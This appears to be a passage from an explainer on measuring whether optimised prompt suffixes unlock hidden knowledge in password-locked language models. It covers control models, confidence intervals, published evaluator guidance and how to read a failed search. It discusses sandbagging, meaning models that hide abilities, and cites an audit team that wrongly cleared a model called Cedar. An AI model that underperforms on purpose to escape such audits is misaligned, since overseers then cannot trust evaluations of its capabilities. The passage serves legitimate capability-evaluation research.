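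Uncertainty is larger when questions are related. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that standard errors were about three times as large once the calculation accounted for the grouping. If the 500 held-out questions cover only 100 facts, they provide far less evidence than 500 unrelated questions would.

An experiment with this many conditions also allows many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models that answer the same questions, and recommends correcting for multiple comparisons. The US standards agency NIST applied a related statistical model to 22 frontier models and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

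These intervals measure how this suffix's score might differ on other questions. They don't account for luck in the search, since another set of 50 runs would produce a different suffix. The evaluator should therefore repeat the whole procedure several times on both models and report every result. Niyigaba and colleagues separated these sources of uncertainty in their work on attention heads by reporting one interval across random sets of heads and another across questions.

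### Two suffixes for the control model

The evaluator tests the control model with the locked model's suffix and also searches for a new suffix on the control model, because each test covers a weakness of the other.

Transferring the suffix to the control model tests the string itself. If the string contains a clue to the answers, or wording that makes many models choose the longest option, the control model's score may rise too. In the invented experiment, it rose by only one point. But optimised suffixes often fail on other models, so the suffix may still contain a shortcut that works only on the locked model.

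A fresh search avoids this problem. It measures how much the same method can raise the score of a model that doesn't know the subject. The comparison is fair only if the evaluator uses the same questions, suffix length, loss and number of runs, and again chooses among 50 suffixes. A fresh search can't show whether the locked model's suffix contains a clue, because it produces a different string. If the two tests disagree, the cautious choice is to subtract the larger gain, which here is 5 points.

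A good control model is hard to find. It should lack the knowledge being tested but otherwise match the model under test, including in its skill at taking tests and its response to prompts. The closest published examples are the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering the data took less than 1% of the computation used for training, but the researchers had to train each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They stopped when the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the biology test, and did not try to match the best models of that size. For a frontier model, probably only the developer could afford to train such a control.

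Controls that are easier to obtain are less well matched. A smaller model may know less about the subject, and an older model certainly lacks facts discovered after its training, but either may also be worse at using shortcuts, which makes the control's gain too small. An evaluator who only wants to test the search method can invent the facts, fine-tune one copy of an open model on them, and then lock it. An untouched copy, which can't know the facts, serves as the control. But a model may store facts from a short fine-tuning run differently from facts it learned throughout pretraining, so a suffix that works on one kind may fail on the other.

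### Guidance from evaluators

Published guidance supports the invented experiment's use of held-out questions but gives less detail on how to explain a gain. The latest is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US, the EU and Japan. The document warns that elicitation can overfit, and calls tuning on the data used for the final result "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". It recommends three separate sets: two to five questions for trying things by hand, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation.

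This division differs from the one in the invented experiment, which uses separate questions for optimising and choosing and holds out half the test. With only 200 to 300 held-out questions, the interval for the net gain would be ±10 to ±13 points. Narrowing it to ±4 points without pairing would take about 2,000 held-out questions. The document describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and recommends power analysis, which means calculating in advance how many questions are needed to detect a given effect.

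The document does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows it closely could report the 51% with a correct interval and still not know how much of it came from knowledge. It builds on a draft by NIST, the US standards agency. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also from NIST, invited comments on that draft until 31 March 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends that researchers establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis, run a pilot study and prevent data leakage. In the invented experiment, the evaluator could run a pilot with a few dozen questions to check whether the search lowers the loss at all before doing 50 full runs on each model.

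METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, has published guidelines mainly for models that carry out long tasks. It recommends improving the model's performance on a development set and then measuring it on a test set, and it treats a much higher score on the development set as a sign of overfitting. METR also suggests, but doesn't strictly require, a demanding check of the whole procedure, in which an evaluator applies the procedure to a password-locked model and verifies that the lock makes no difference to the final score. The suffix in the invented experiment fails this check because the model scores 51% with the suffix and 62% with the password.

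METR classes refusals and simple formatting errors as *spurious* failures, which an evaluator may repair during the final test or even count as successes. This rule is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating a dangerous model, but it would be risky on a multiple-choice test. If a model refused 100 of the 500 held-out questions, counting them all as correct would add 20 percentage points to its score without any evidence that it can answer them correctly. It would be better to make the model answer those questions and score its answers.

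### Reading different patterns of results

| Result on held-out questions | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Large gain, and the control model gains little from either suffix | Much of the gain is probably elicitation |
| The control model gains as much from the same suffix | The suffix contains a clue or triggers a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the subject |
| The control model gains as much, but only from its own suffix | The search can raise scores on this test without knowledge, so the gain is weak evidence |
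| No gain, despite a high score on the optimisation or selection questions | The search memorised answers, or the evaluator picked a lucky suffix |
| Random suffixes work as well as the optimised one | The gain doesn't depend on the search; if the score is well above chance, knowledge is still possible |
| The score rises from far below 25% to about 25% | The suffix made the choices random; the low starting score is the evidence of knowledge |
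| The score with the suffix is higher than with the password | The password doesn't restore everything, or the suffix adds a shortcut |
| No gain from the suffix, but a large one from the password | The model has the ability and the search missed it |
| No gain from the suffix, and nobody has a password | It remains open whether the model has the ability |

The invented result is closest to the first row, but the control model's 5-point gain is too large to ignore. The evaluator can use the same held-out questions to check for label preferences and shortcuts. If anyone picks a new suffix based on these checks, the 500 questions are no longer held out, and the evaluator needs new ones.

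A result in the second or third row means only that this test can't separate knowledge from shortcuts, though a test with fewer shortcuts might. The model under test may still have the knowledge.

### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the evaluator runs the same search on a model whose abilities nobody knows, and the held-out score goes from 27% to 28%. If the scores are treated as independent, the gain is 1 ± 5.5 points, which does not show that the suffix has no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures changes in how models behave, fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference. If the evaluator had set that limit at 10 points, the whole interval would lie inside it and the result would count as no difference, but with a limit of 5 points the result would be inconclusive.

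Even a precise zero says something only about this suffix, since the search may have missed a better one. The evaluator can estimate how likely that is by running the same search on several locked models that are known to have the ability. Say that the search succeeds on 60% of them, that it never finds a gain when the ability is absent, and that the evaluator thought it equally likely that the new model had the ability or lacked it. After one failed search, the probability that the model has the ability is

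$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 29\%$$

If the search succeeds on only 10% of the locked models, the probability falls from 50% to 47%, so the failed search gives the evaluator almost no information. Repeating a weak search doesn't help much, because the runs are likely to fail for the same reason. The calculation also assumes that the new model is about as easy to unlock as the locked ones, which may be wrong if it sandbags without having been trained to.

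People can miss hidden abilities even after a lot of effort. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, the auditing team that wrongly cleared Cedar had 160 person-hours to examine the five models. METR accepts that nobody can rule out a better method, since another team might try 100 strategies and find one that brings a large improvement within a week. METR therefore asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically, and suggests having another team try.

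If a suffix search fails, the next step is to change the model's weights or activations. Che and colleagues found that the success of such tampering predicted the success of new prompt attacks, and usually gave a conservative estimate of it. If fine-tuning on unrelated text also leaves the score at 27%, there is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. If the score rises to 60%, the model probably already had the ability and the suffix search was too weak to elicit it.

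A failed search is still worth publishing. The AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative results too, so that colleagues don't repeat the work. For a suffix search, a useful report includes the loss, the suffix length, the number of runs and the success rate on locked models. Without that success rate, readers can't tell whether the model had no hidden capability or the search failed to find it.
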